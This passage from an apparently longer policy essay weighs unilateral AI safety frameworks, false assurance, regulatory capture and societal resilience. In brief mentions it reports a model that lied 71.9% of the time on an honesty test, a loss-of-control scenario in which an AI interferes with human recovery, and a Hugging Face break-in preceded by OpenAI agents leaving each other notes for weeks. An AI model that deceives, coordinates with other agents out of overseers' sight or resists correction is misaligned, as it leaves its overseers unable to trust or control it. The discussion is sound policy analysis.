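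Glover accepts the replaceability argument in the remaining cases, where the replacement is complete and no side effect outweighs it. He adds, half joking, that people who accept it should sometimes keep quiet about it. That is sensible advice for an AI company, because announcing that a rule is pointless unless everyone follows it makes others less likely to follow it.

### What has adopting first achieved?

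A company that adopts a rule alone can help it spread by showing that the rule is workable, making it easier for others to adopt by solving the technical problems first, and giving lawmakers a text to copy. Anthropic's safety framework is the best test of this so far, because the company published it before any of its rivals had one.

Anthropic (2026) reviewed the results when it replaced the policy in February. The framework had pushed it to develop better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, and some other companies had since built similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the EU then began to require such frameworks.

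This is the company's assessment of its own policy, but Model Republic, a critic that accuses several AI companies of breaking their promises, also describes California's and New York's laws as built around the companies' voluntary frameworks. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, as essentially a federal version of the two state laws. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without Anthropic, but lawmakers probably found it easier to require what leading companies were already doing.

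The less demanding parts of the framework have spread much further than the most demanding one, the requirement that developers stop training if their safeguards are inadequate. California's law does not include this requirement, and Anthropic, whose original policy did, has given it up.

Anthropic also reports two failures. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this wasn't strong evidence that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. The federal government also did much less than Anthropic had hoped.

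A company may be unable to implement some future safeguards alone, so it couldn't set an example by adopting them. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from the world's most capable state hackers. RAND considered this level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need help from the national security community.

### False assurance

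A rule can do harm if people believe it protects them more than it does. Suppose there are 1,000 attempted attacks a year and 100 succeed. A rule that only some developers adopt cuts the attempts to 800, but hospitals and banks hear that AI is now safe and spend less on their own security, so 13% of attempts succeed instead of 10%. Successful attacks rise from 100 to 104, even though the rule reduced attempts as intended.

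There is no good evidence on how often this happens with AI, but several companies have led the public to expect more protection than they delivered. According to Model Republic, xAI's 2025 framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding.

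A company can also have two safety policies, of which only the weaker is legally binding. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Model Republic says this document is much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. Customers may assume that California can enforce the better-known voluntary policy, but the state would mainly be enforcing the compliance framework.

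Adopting a strict rule when rivals don't can make a company's safety tests less trustworthy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. If a test showed otherwise, Anthropic might have had to slow down while its rivals kept going. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions because of this. But the more a rule would set a company back, the more tempting it is to declare its models safe, and outsiders have trouble telling whether that temptation influenced a result.

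These problems are a better reason to check companies' claims than to abandon their rules. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that safety shouldn't depend on which chief executive is in charge. Until outsiders can check and penalise companies, an adopter can at least avoid adding to the false assurance by saying plainly what its rule doesn't cover and that other companies' models may have no such protection.

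### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Established companies sometimes support regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals more. If a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 10%. The large company may gain more from having fewer competitors than it pays to comply.

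Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, raised this suspicion in September 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown and an exemption from antitrust law. He said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about Silicon Valley's established firms. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the proposed slowdown a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

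The timing of these warnings adds to the suspicion. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models are reducing their commercial lead.

The critics also have financial interests. Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticised, and Chinese developers would lose customers if Americans stopped using open-weight models. If such interests were enough to discredit an argument, hardly anyone in the industry could take part in the debate.

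A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be justified. DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, but the ozone layer still needed protecting. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they wanted customers who couldn't buy legally. The bootleggers' support is a good reason to read the details of the law carefully, but it doesn't show that the ban was wrong.

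For AI, the details include who has to comply. Anthropic's policy says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. On Mowshowitz's first reading, the FRONTIER Act's full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Both are evidence against the idea that the companies mainly want to burden start-ups. Such a scheme could still hurt a fast-growing rival just as the rival became a threat, and a regulator could lower the thresholds later.

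Exempting small companies also leaves a gap, because a small developer can build a dangerous model. A government that wants to protect both competition and safety could require the same tests of every sufficiently capable model and pay for the smaller companies' tests. The Multilateral Fund gave similar financial help to poorer countries that had to stop using CFCs.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security threats without breaking antitrust law, but only if they regularly release capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. This would help smaller firms, which could build on the released models. But safety would depend heavily on the evaluations, since nobody could recall a model if the evaluators had missed something.

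Ferguson had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" only a month before his warning, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He also thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling. If he was right, a modest testing requirement probably wouldn't leave the market to a few firms, though an agreement between the leading developers to limit their output might.

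### Preparing for models without the rule

Some researchers think governments should put less effort into keeping dangerous AI abilities out of people's hands and more into preparing society to withstand them. The best-known defence of this resilience view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI model often lacks the information needed to tell whether a request is harmful. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the user will send it to willing customers or use it to steal passwords. An email provider can see who sent the message, how many people received it and where its links lead, so it is better able to stop the fraud. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies makes everyone depend on those companies' models, so one flaw could affect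 many people.

Resilience works against every model, including those of holdouts. In the earlier fraud example, 64% of the harm remains when half the stopped attempts succeed elsewhere. If banks then improve their checks so that half the remaining frauds fail, the figure falls to 32%. If every stopped attempt had succeeded elsewhere, the rule would have achieved nothing, but the banks' checks would still have halved the harm.

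The measures are mostly familiar. Software makers can install security updates automatically, DNA suppliers can screen their orders, and hospitals can practise working without their computers. Many of these measures would be worth the money even if AI stopped improving. But they take time, and organisations that have put off basic security for years may not start now.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, argues that the cost of building a model with a dangerous ability falls quickly once one company has done it, so the ability will eventually spread. She calls the period before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare.

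Toner's argument is a good answer to the replaceability argument for developers who adopt the rule. Defenders have a buffer in which to prepare only if the first companies to build a dangerous ability keep it under control. If the leading developer published its model's weights on the day it finished training, attackers and defenders would get the model at the same time. A safety rule that some developers never adopt can therefore protect people by delaying the harm, as long as someone uses the delay to prepare.

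Much of that work is still only planned. Anthropic plans to identify the most likely ways someone could use AI to create new biological weapons, and to send policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. The recommendations could be useful, but a health ministry would still have to pay for the laboratories and staff.

### Harms that leave no time to adapt

Resilience works best when people can learn from the first few failures. A bank that loses money to a new kind of fraud can change its checks the following week. People would have far less time to adapt to an engineered pandemic. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about a millionfold in 100 days, and regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

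Defenders of resilience can reply that much of the preparation happens before the outbreak. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, monitor sewage for new viruses and pay for factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. These measures would slow a pandemic and save lives, but some people would still die before a vaccine arrived. It therefore still makes sense to stop models from helping to design the virus.

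Loss of control is harder still, because an AI system that people can no longer stop might interfere with their attempts to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will lose control suddenly. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, with people keeping control of important decisions and correcting mistakes. If they are right, resilience may be enough to handle most of the danger.

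The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that people may not notice mistakes in time, since OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes for weeks beforehand. That incident was recoverable, but with a much more capable system, the first serious failure could also be the last one people had a chance to correct. A few months' delay would then help only if governments used it to bring the remaining developers under the rule.
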